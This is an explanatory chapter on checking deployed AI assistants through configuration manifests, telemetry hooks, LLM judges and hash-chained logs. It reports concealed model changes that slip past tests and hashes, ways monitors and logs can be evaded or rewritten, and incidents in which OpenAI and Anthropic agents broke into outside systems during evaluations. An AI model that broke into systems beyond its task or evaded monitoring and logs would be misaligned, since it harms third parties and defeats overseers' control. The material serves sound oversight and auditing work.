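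The second part gives a number of questions that is always enough when ε is above zero. Some set of question-and-reply pairs must have probabilities under A and B that differ by at least ε. The tester counts how often results fall into that set and guesses A or B according to which expected frequency is nearer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true one, the guess is wrong with probability at most δ if

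N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 800 × ln 40, or about 2,950 questions.

The figure of 2,950 is a worst case. If B gives an unmistakably wrong answer to 5% of questions and A never does, 59 questions will reveal at least one such answer with 95% probability. By the advantage formula, any test with 5% error in each direction needs at least 18 questions. The number needed for ε = 0.05 is therefore between 18 and 2,950, depending on how easy the differences are to recognise. The upper figure also assumes that the tester knows which replies to count, and testing is harder for someone who doesn't know what changed.

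If ε = 0, the advantage is zero for every N, so more questions from the same distribution don't help. A hash comparison still detects the change without any questions, provided that the manifest lists the component. But ε depends on the questions. Two versions of Robin could behave identically on questions about kettles and quite differently when a customer threatens to sue, and a tester can always write new questions about lawsuits. The theorem applies to a particular way of sampling and doesn't show that testing in general can't detect a change.

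Su and colleagues tested whether this can happen in practice by making concealed changes that barely affected ordinary test results but caused harmful answers in certain other circumstances. The altered systems gave harmful answers to 48.3%, 81.0% and 100% of 58 separate test inputs, depending on the model. When the change was in a listed component, the hash detected it. When a similar change was in an unlisted component, neither the ordinary tests nor the hashes detected it, and 86.2% of the answers to the separate inputs were harmful.

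The paper treats the first of these changes as a case of ε = 0 because one altered model made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary task. That evidence is too weak to establish an exact zero. If the 120 tasks are a random sample, complete agreement is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2.5%. Two models can also make the same decision but word it differently. The paper suggests that more capable models carry out such changes more reliably, but its evidence is three models from two families, and the Llama model caused less harm than a slightly smaller Qwen model. Still, ε doesn't have to be exactly zero for a test suite to miss an important difference, which is the practical danger.

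### What the manifest leaves out

The same study shows how much depends on the third premise, that the manifest covers everything that affects the property. Su and colleagues' manifest did not list the sampling temperature or the chat template. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3% of the outputs, and adding an instruction through the chat template changed 77.5%. The hashes matched in every case. In repeats with other models and seeds, unlisted changes affected between 15.8% and 100% of outputs. A missing component is simple to add once someone has identified it, and the paper's recommended manifest includes a hash of the chat template. Robin's manifest already has rows for both the temperature and the template.

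The hashes also caused needless alarms. A paraphrase of the system prompt and a minor software update both produced a mismatch, although every decision stayed the same. If a company treats each mismatch as an attack, its staff will soon ignore mismatches. It makes more sense to respond to a mismatch by inspecting the component and rerunning the relevant tests. Su and colleagues likewise recommend human review, and they advise evaluators to publish every score with a list of the components that the manifest covers and a list of the behaviours that the tests probe.

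The most often neglected row is probably the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and compared them with a widely used reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, sampling settings and hardware the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one small DeepSeek reasoning model got 78.5% right on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

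Much of the GSM8K gap came from defaults that a user might never notice. Ollama applied a penalty for repeated words, and removing it raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even with the option meant to pass the prompt through unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. After correcting these defaults, Pape and colleagues still found smaller differences caused by rounding and by shortcuts that make the engines faster. No single shortcut made the models consistently better or worse.

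The developer probably tested the model on one serving engine, and the host may run another. The digest of the weights will still match the developer's, but the test results may not apply to the host's engine. Hashing the serving software reveals that the engines differ. The shop must then repeat the tests on the host's engine or find some other reason to believe that the results still apply.

Even the engine's name and version may not be specific enough to predict a model's replies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the part of one engine that computes attention, a central step in a language model's arithmetic, altered the text of replies to between 39% and 55% of prompts, though different text need not change the score. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that routing rules in front of the engine can send customers to another version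 of the model. A manifest of the original model would still match, because its files would be unchanged.

Some influences on a model's output come from outside its files and settings. Engines save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the rounding. Pape and colleagues saw small numerical shifts when they processed four prompts at a time instead of one. Batch size depends on how many people are asking questions, so a manifest can list the rules for forming batches but not the batch that Robin's next customer will be in. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a paper about quantisation (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory), also describes server instances that gave different answers despite having the same build and configuration.

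Equal manifests therefore don't guarantee equal replies, and it would be a mistake to require them. The practical goal is to keep the rate of bad replies within the range that the tests measured. An average score may not be enough to check this. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that a compressed version of one model differed from the original by a net six correct answers out of 31,275, even though 436 answers had become worse and a similar number had improved. If the worse answers are about refunds and the better ones about opening hours, the shop has a problem that the average won't show.

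### Unchanged weights and worse answers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the company's infrastructure rather than to the models themselves, so a digest of the weights would not have helped. Whether a fuller manifest would have helped depends on the bug.

The first was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer input limit. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how traffic was spread across servers greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of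 server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages from the same person tended to go to the same wrong server.

Every server could have matched its own manifest while requests were being misrouted. To find the error, somebody would have had to record which configuration handled each request and compare it with the intended one. An auditor who checked only ten random requests in the early weeks would have missed the misrouting about 92% of the time.

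The second bug was a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to some servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. If the manifest had listed the faulty setting, the manifest's hash would have changed. But Anthropic made the change on purpose and didn't know it was faulty, so staff would presumably have approved the new hash along with the deployment.

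The third is the hardest case for a manifest. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software on these chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed an older fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the highest-scoring tokens, which returned completely wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. A hash would have recorded the new code, but the fault was in other software that had not changed and would have matched its hash before, during and after the incident.

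Anthropic's tests missed the deterioration that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the final answer may miss it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing the live system is the right response, because checking each component separately would have missed the fault in the third case.

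A second episode, in the spring of 2026, offers more support for manifests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made the product worse but did not affect the API. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

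The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. A product manifest with separate rows for settings, software and the system prompt would have given investigators three dates and three components to examine. Anthropic surely had records of its own releases, so the manifest would have been more useful to a customer who saw only that the tool had become worse. It could not have shown that any of the changes was harmful. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the prompt line. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anyone who had relied on the earlier results would have been wrong about the product, even though the hash was correct and the test report was accurate.

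### An unchanged persona file with a growing memory

An assistant can also change without a new release. Suppose the shop lets Robin keep notes on past conversations and consult them later. Its name, instructions and weights stay the same, and the persona file still has the digest PROMPT-1, but the text that reaches the model differs from the text in the tests.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The assistant finds the first patient's notes, which are relevant to the question, and includes private details from them in its reply. Nobody attacks the system, and each storage and retrieval step works as designed.

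The effect of memory on an assistant's safety is hard to measure. When researchers ran an assistant through 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, unsafe replies accumulated over time, but this also happened with an assistant that had no memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse. So the researchers froze copies of the memory after different numbers of interactions and asked the assistant the same questions with each copy, without letting it store the answers. They counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. The violation rate rose as memory grew, and changing the order of the interactions made little difference.

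Al-Tawaha and colleagues took many of the questions from cases in which at least one memory design had already failed, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary use. But randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates, so the trend is unlikely to be just a result of how the questions were selected.

Memory can affect an agent's actions as well as its words. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, then gave agents tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. In all eight models tested, the preferences still affected the settings the agent chose for its tool calls. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of the calls became worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their scenarios to stress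 this weakness, so these rates too are higher than a shop should expect.

Even a single long session can alter the persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy questions unrelated to the work, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might answer in a fresh conversation that it had no preferences, but choose Python after hours of coding. The researchers scored how closely the replies kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length.

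That comparison across models used one representative session, and a stated fondness for Python is harmless in itself. But a persona configuration is supposed to fix tone and limits, and here both changed while the model stayed the same. The shift tended to appear early instead of growing steadily, so keeping sessions short might not prevent it. In chats without tools, some models also became less reliable at following instructions about output format. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

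Adding the memory to the manifest wouldn't solve the problem, because its digest would change after almost every conversation and nobody could test each new state before the next customer arrived. The shop could instead list the rules for what Robin stores, how long Robin keeps it and which customers' notes Robin may consult. It could then test Robin with several saved memories of different sizes and include their digests in the test report, so that each result refers to a known state. For a shop assistant, it may be simplest to clear the memory after each customer, which returns Robin to the state the shop tested.

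Retrieved text raises the same difficulty. The shop can hash its own returns policy, but not what a web search will find tomorrow. The best it can do in advance is list the permitted sources and test how Robin responds to bad ones.

The rest of the checking has to happen while the system runs. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the question and the retrieved notes before the model replies. It predicts violations from signs such as a mismatch between the people named in the question and those named in the notes. On held-out questions, it caught 97.0% of violations in one evaluation and 98.4% in another. A monitor like this can't run earlier, because the system retrieves the notes only after the customer asks a question.

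## Where telemetry hooks sit and what they record

A monitor of that kind works only if other code passes it the question and the retrieved notes. A telemetry hook can do this by emitting a record of both each time the program reaches the line that sends a request to the model.

Hooks are easily confused with the logs, monitors and guardrails that work alongside them. Suppose the shop gives Robin a tool that issues refunds. A hook emits a record each time Robin uses the tool, and the log stores those records. A monitor checks the records and, for example, alerts a manager to the twentieth refund in a day. A guardrail blocks certain actions, such as any refund over £50. One piece of code can do several of these jobs, and in many agent tools a "hook" can block an action as well as report it. If the shop has only hooks and a log, its refunds are recorded in detail but may never be reviewed.

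### Five places for a hook

| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's client code | The request as sent, the reply and the delay | Whatever the host adds or changes | Shop |
| Gateway | Requests and replies from every program that uses it | Calls that go around it, and the inside of tools | Gateway's operator |
| Agent runtime | Each proposed tool call, its inputs and its result | What a tool does internally, and the host's side | Whoever runs the agent |
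| Serving engine | The final tokens, the settings in force and the timing | What the shop does with the reply | Host |
| Model's activations | The numbers inside the model as it works | Everything outside the model | Host |

Client code is the easiest place to add telemetry hooks. Greptime (2026), a company that sells a telemetry database, shows how to add them to a Python program with a single line. But it is easy to miss calls this way. If a colleague writes a script that reaches the model through a different library, the script emits no records. A gateway, which is a server that passes requests from many programs to one or more models, reduces this problem if the programs have no other route to the model.

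The agent runtime is the program that calls the model, runs the tools the model requests and returns the results to it. A hook there can block a tool call before it runs. However, if the tool runs a program that the model wrote, the hook may record the program's text but not the connections the program opens.

Only a hook at the serving engine can capture the final text that reaches the model. A hash of that text could have exposed the retired instructions that reached the Grok bot in July 2025. The hook could also record settings the operator never chose, such as the penalty for repeated words that Pape and colleagues found in Ollama.

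Hosts also measure speed at this point. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines metrics for the duration of a request, the time to the first token and the time per token after that. A sudden change in these figures may mean the host has changed its hardware or its model. The shop can time the replies itself, but its figures will include network delays.

The deepest position is inside the model. At each layer, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and a hook can copy them as they pass. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, turns a list h into a score such as

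p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. A high score might mean that the activations resemble those from earlier examples of deception, and it can come before the model has written a word. The score is only as good as the examples, and someone has to recheck the probe whenever the model's weights change. Keeping the raw activations is rarely practical. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per token in each, a conversation of 2,500 tokens would fill about 3.3 gigabytes, so a hook would normally keep just the score.

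### One record, field by field

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, so one company's monitoring software can read records from another's. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. If the customer gives an order number with the kettle question, Robin's answer produces at least three spans: a model call that requests the order lookup, the lookup itself, and a second model call that writes the reply. A shared trace identifier links the spans.

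The table combines the three into one record. Its field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. "None" means that the conventions list no field for the item under model calls or tool calls, so the shop would have to add its own.

| Item | Example | OpenTelemetry field | How the shop knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:07 | Part of every span | Its own clock |
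| Request identifier | Trace 7f3a; host's reply 91c2 | Trace identifier; `gen_ai.response.id` | First is its own; second comes from the host |
| Manifest hash | ROOT-1 | None | Partly first-hand |
| Model requested | shop-model | `gen_ai.request.model` | First-hand |
| Model returned | shop-model-0901 | `gen_ai.response.model` | Copied from the host |
| Tokens in and out | 2,445 and 86 | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `output_tokens` | Usually copied from the host |
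| Tool call | Order lookup, order 5512, found | `gen_ai.tool.name`, plus optional fields for inputs and result | First-hand, as the shop runs the tool |
| Filter result | Shop's filter: passed; host's filter: passed | None | First-hand for its own filter, copied for the host's |
| Reviewer decision | Correct answer, checked by a colleague at 16:40 | None | First-hand |

The field that names the responding model is the most likely to mislead. The conventions require the exact name of the model used, but the shop's software can only copy the name that the host sends back, so a match with the requested name doesn't prove that the host ran that model. A mismatch can also be harmless. In Greptime's example, a program requests gpt-4o and the reply comes from gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated version of the same model. The provider's name is also partly a guess because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's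 format, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one.

The manifest hash combines digests that the shop can compute itself, for its prompt, tool descriptions and documents, with digests of the weights and serving software that it has to take from the host. It is better to hash the prompt, tools and settings as the program sends them than to read ROOT-1 from the approval file at startup and copy it into every record, because the copied value would show the approved configuration whatever was running. Hashing a few pages of text takes well under a millisecond. Nobody can hash hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every question, so that part of the record can only repeat a digest from when the host loaded the files.

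The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, at the old address, now redirects readers to the new one. Before the move, the project had told makers of existing hooks to keep emitting the older field names by default and to offer the newest ones as an option. Two programs in the same shop may therefore use different names for the same field, and a monitor that looks for one name will miss the other. Until a stable version exists, the shop should store the version of the conventions with each record.

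### How much to keep

OpenTelemetry's hooks should not record instructions, customers' messages or replies by default, because these are large and often private. The default record of the kettle conversation would show an order lookup and a short reply but not its text, so it would look much the same if Robin had promised a refund.

The shop could switch on full content, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules permit it. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, the project recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the record. The manager who watches Robin's response times then doesn't need access to what customers wrote. (Privacy law also limits what the shop may keep.)

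An upload hook can send the text to that separate store. It can also alter the text first, for example by removing card numbers, and any content fields in the ordinary record should then contain the altered version. This protects customers, but the stored conversation may differ from the one the model received. If a reviewer needs the exact text the model received, the shop could save a hash of the original made with a secret random value, and keep the original for a short time under tighter access.

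Sampling saves storage but can miss rare events. A monthly report based on 1% of conversations may look fine, since averages such as response time need only a few hundred examples. But if Robin makes forbidden promises in 60 of 10,000 conversations, a random 1% sample would miss all 60 about 55% of the time.

Software can decide whether to keep a span when it begins or when it ends. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at the start for this decision, including the type of operation, the requested model and the server's address. None of them depends on the reply, so software that decides this early can't favour conversations that went wrong. If it waits until the end, it can keep every conversation in which a filter flagged something or a tool failed, but it has to hold all the others in memory until then. For Robin, a sensible rule would be to keep every conversation that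 involves a refund or is flagged by a filter, plus a random sample of the rest to show what the filters miss.

### When the log stops working

A telemetry hook will eventually be unable to write a record because a disk is full or the log server is down. It can either let the system continue without the record, which is called failing open, or block the action until the record is saved, which is called failing closed.

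Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, use both. Their agent turns a plain-language request into a chart from a company's database. The model may propose a tool call, ask the user a question or finish, and ordinary software decides whether to carry out the proposal. Hooks run in a fixed order:

```
run starts → save state → before model → after model
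→ before tool → after tool, or tool error → save state → ...
```

At each point, a hook can let the agent continue, pause for a person's answer, report that an outside service has failed, or block the run. The approval hook computes a SHA-256 hash of the tool's name and its inputs in canonical form, and each approval works only once. If a user approves a database query and the model then changes the date range, the hash no longer matches and the software requests approval again.

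The audit hook, which writes the log, fails open. Wu and colleagues argue that losing one telemetry record shouldn't silently become a business decision, so an action that the other hooks permit still goes ahead, and the software records the audit failure in the run's own trace. The hooks for approval, saved state and repeated calls fail closed, because without them the agent would lose a protection or the ability to recover.

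The researchers introduced faults in ten scenarios, including a failed audit write and an approval whose inputs changed afterwards. The software behaved as specified every time, and no unapproved action had an outside effect. The designers had anticipated all of these faults, so the result is closer to ten passed software tests than to an estimate of reliability in daily use. The wider evaluation was also small. The agent met every criterion on six of eight database tasks.

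Failing open suits this agent because its database queries can only read data, and real queries already need approval. Robin's order lookups are similar. But refunds take money out of the shop, and the record may be the only evidence of why, so the software should write the record first and refuse the refund if it can't. Customers would then wait for refunds whenever the log server was down. The shop could make these delays rarer by saving records on a local disk until the server returns.

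Failing open can also change the model's input. In govllm, an open-source monitoring system, the gateway normally adds a line to the conversation that names the task and the rules that apply. If the database that holds this information is unreachable, the chat continues without the line. The model could then receive different instructions for two customers while the system seems unchanged, and a record of only the configuration's name would not show the difference.

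### Turning records into findings

The simplest monitor is a threshold. Some thresholds need no statistics. For example, someone should look if a record's manifest hash differs from ROOT-1 or the returned model isn't on the approved list. A threshold on a daily count has to allow for chance. Suppose Robin's filter normally blocks 1% of 2,000 replies a day, so the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.5. An alarm at 34 blocked replies would seldom go off by chance and would usually catch a day when the rate doubled. It would usually miss a rise to 25 a day, but the shop could notice that by adding up the counts over several weeks.

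Customers ask different questions every day, so these counts may change even if the system doesn't. To avoid this, the shop can send the live system the same 50 test questions each morning, through the same route as customers' questions, and compare the answers with those from the approved version. The test questions should cover the refund rule and the other most important limits. They won't detect changes on subjects they leave out, and a host that recognised them could handle them differently.

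For open-ended conversations, many companies ask a second model to judge the replies. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes govllm and tests how well small models do this job. In govllm, the gateway emits an event for each chat reply, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 1 on criteria such as privacy and transparency. With wᵢ as the weight of criterion i and sᵢ as its score, the total is

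S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

The software also excludes any model that scores below the minimum for any criterion. Without these minimums, a reply with a privacy score of 0.1 and a clarity score of 1.0 would get a high total of 0.82 if privacy had a weight of 0.2 and clarity 0.8. A new model must pass a set of test prompts and then get a person's approval before it serves users. If its scores later drop too far, the software quarantines it for further tests.

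In the paper's description of the pipeline, the web page that displays the chat requests the score after the reply arrives, though in an earlier passage the gateway does this. If the web page does this, a program that calls the gateway directly produces a log event but no score, and a dashboard of average scores would omit its conversations.

To test the judges, Dussert assembled 49 prompts and replies, some with clear violations, some without and some borderline. Each came with four yes-or-no questions and their expected answers. Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters answered the questions in three orders. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the expected ones.

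| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9 | 74.5 | 60.7 |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| mistral:7b | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The largest model scored barely above the 50% or so expected from random guessing, and its score on every criterion was the same in all three question orders. A judge that gave the same answer to everything would also produce that pattern, so the stable scores don't show that the model judges well. The best judge's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the questions came in the mixed order. Judges also sometimes described a violation correctly in their reasons and then marked the reply as compliant.

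Giving each criterion to the judge that handled it best raised agreement to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge averaged over the three orders. But Dussert chose the judges and scored the panel on the same 49 cases, which favours the panel. The sample is also too small to settle whether the panel is better, since Dussert puts the true margin of error for a single criterion at nearly 30 percentage points either way. Dussert did not test larger commercial models, which may do much better.

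Agreement of about 72% would be a poor basis for alarms. The study doesn't report missed violations and false alarms separately. But suppose a judge catches 72% of bad replies and wrongly flags 28% of good ones. If 50 of Robin's 10,000 replies are bad, the judge flags 36 of them along with 2,786 good ones. A colleague would have to read nearly 80 flagged replies, on average, to find each real problem.

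Dussert proposes asking a person when judges disagree, which makes sense for borderline cases. However, several judges score the same reply only in govllm's comparison mode. On live traffic, each criterion has a single judge, so there is no disagreement to measure. Dussert also hasn't tested the quarantine mechanism on data from a live system. If the operator replaces the judge or reorders its questions, Robin's scores could fall even though Robin hasn't changed. The judge's model, prompt and question order therefore need their own manifest, and each score should be recorded with that manifest's hash.

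### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal evaluation, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

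OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, another 29 days later. The email went to a public address for security tips, and the agency's staff didn't see it until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

Both OpenAI and Services Australia had records of the break-in. OpenAI had stored its evaluation runs in enough detail to reconstruct, weeks later, which kinds of files the agent had read and what it had written. It found the case through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia staff went through the agency's own logs in September to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI had left out. Parliament received correspondence but not the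 logs, so outsiders can't judge how complete either set of records was.

In June, no person or program recognised the break-in from those records and acted. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

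The case also shows the limits of recording only metadata. A record with only token counts and the name of a web tool would have shown an agent using the web for research, which was its task. The evidence was in the instructions the agent sent to the server, and a hook in the agent runtime could have passed them to a monitor before they left OpenAI's systems. Storing that much detail makes a later search possible but expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

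According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The delay was unrelated to telemetry. Kwon later conceded that the company should have warned those affected sooner, even with partial information.

Anthropic, too, found break-ins by its agents in old records, while auditing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. Automated detection may not have found any of the two companies' breakouts, as The Next Web concludes, but automated monitoring did give a warning before the best-known one, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an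 improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

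## Whether a telemetry record is complete and unaltered

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct these break-ins weeks later because they had kept detailed logs. But a log can be misleading unless it has three properties. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed a record since the software wrote it. It is complete if it has a record of every relevant event, and truthful if each record accurately describes what happened.

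Suppose Robin's host answers 9,000 of the month's 10,000 conversations with the approved model and, to save money, sends the other 1,000 to a cheaper one. It keeps an accurate, unedited record of each of the 9,000 and no record of the rest. This log has integrity, and it is complete as a log of the approved model, but it is missing the tenth of Robin's conversations that the shop most needs to know about.

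The host could also record all 10,000 conversations under the approved model's name. That log would be complete and unaltered, but 1,000 of its records would be false. If the host instead recorded the cheaper model correctly and changed the name just before an audit, the log would lack integrity.

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record). Zhao (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "Robin's log is complete" fails this test because it doesn't specify whether the log should cover the approved model or every customer.

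### A chain of four records

A hash chain is the usual protection for integrity. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, each record has a sequence number i and a hash

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the record's content in canonical form and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the record before it. The first record uses an agreed starting value. Here are four records from Robin's log, with labels in place of the real hashes.

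| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 5512 | START | LINK-1 |
| 2 | Refunded £450 on order 5512 | LINK-1 | LINK-2 |
| 3 | Told the customer about the refund | LINK-2 | LINK-3 |
| 4 | Looked up order 5530 | LINK-3 | LINK-4 |

If someone changes £450 to £45 in record 2, a verifier who recomputes that record's hash gets LINK-2*, which doesn't match the stored LINK-2. The editor can store LINK-2* instead, but record 3 still lists LINK-2 as the previous hash. Updating that entry changes record 3's own hash to LINK-3*, which doesn't match the LINK-3 stored in record 4. Deleting record 2 instead leaves a gap in the numbering.

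But the editor can keep recomputing links to the end of the log. The formula is public, and the computation takes almost no time, even for a long log. Once LINK-2*, LINK-3* and LINK-4* have replaced the old values, every check succeeds, and a verifier who sees only the log can't tell that it ever contained £450.

The shop could detect the rebuilt chain if it had already received LINK-4, because the new chain ends in LINK-4*. LINK-2 or LINK-3 would also work, but LINK-1 would not, because it doesn't depend on the record that changed. A hash held by an outsider doesn't protect records written after it. If the shop holds only LINK-2, the host can still rewrite or remove records 3 and 4.

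A secret key limits who can rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a log in which nobody can compute a valid hash without a key. In 500 trials on ten-record logs, the software detected every attempt by an attacker without the key to edit, delete, reorder or forge a record. A host that holds the key to its own log can rebuild the chain as easily as before, so the key protects the log only from intruders and employees who don't have it.

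Signatures have the same weakness if the company under investigation holds the signing key. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed, and describes signing as a way for third parties to verify a log without relying on the original system. That grading is too generous when the company holds the key. Its signature shows that it endorses this version of the log, but it may have signed another version earlier.

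### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The simplest remedy is for the host to send the shop its latest hash every hour. If the two might later disagree about what the host sent, they can use a time-stamping service. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the host submits a hash and the service returns a signed token containing the hash and the time, without seeing the log. The token shows that the log existed in that form by that time, but the host could obtain tokens for two different logs and later produce whichever suited it.

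A public append-only log makes this harder. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its entries form a Merkle tree, which also lets anyone check that a newer version of the log still contains the older one. If the host has to publish one hash an hour under its own name, anyone who looked could see a second hash for the same hour. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain jointly, for the same purpose. It also warns that if the company runs the append-only log itself, outsiders still have to trust it.

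The host can still rewrite the current hour's records before it publishes their hash, so the interval between published hashes should be short for a log of refunds.

The shop has a duty to delete old customer data, and aiAuthZ lets it do so while keeping the hashes permanently. The chain covers digests of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the software can erase a customer's words after the retention period without breaking the chain. It also adds a record of the erasure. As with secret prompts, short messages need to be hashed with a random value so that no one can guess them from their digests.

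### Logs of systems that change themselves

Hash chains are especially useful for a system that rewrites its own configuration, because an approved manifest soon goes out of date. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulates a credit-screening agent that adapts when a regulator reinterprets a rule. The agent may change its instructions and how it uses tools, but not a model's weights. A program called the gate tests each proposed change on past cases and writes a record to a hash chain before the change can take effect. The record includes digests of the configuration before and after the change, so it combines a manifest hash with a telemetry record.

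In one simulated run, the agent proposed that a customer's match with a formal list of designated persons should no longer be a reason for a flag. The change would have removed 287 false alarms and added four. It would also have made 864 of 6,696 previously correct decisions wrong, so the gate rejected it. A reviewer can use the log to see the proposal, its test result and the reason for the rejection.

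The experiments produced 540 logs with 43,814 records, and all of them passed verification. (A table later in the paper counts only 90 verified logs, probably those from the main version of the system.) Nobody had tried to falsify the logs, so the result shows that the logging software worked, but not how well it would resist an attacker. Passing verification also doesn't show that the changes were good. Six adaptive versions were each run 90 times, so the 540 logs evidently include those from the version without a proper gate, which passed even though that version accepted 309 harmful changes.

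Akhtyamov warns that the log makes configuration changes auditable but does not make a hosted model's behaviour reproducible, partly because the provider can change the model. A company using GPT-4o in April 2025 could have kept a perfect log of its own prompts and still found no explanation in it for the model's sudden flattery. Reproducing behaviour would also require fixed model versions and settings, saved tool results and regular test prompts. Akhtyamov's experiments could not test this because the simulated agent was a fixed rule with random errors in 2% of cases and contained no language model.

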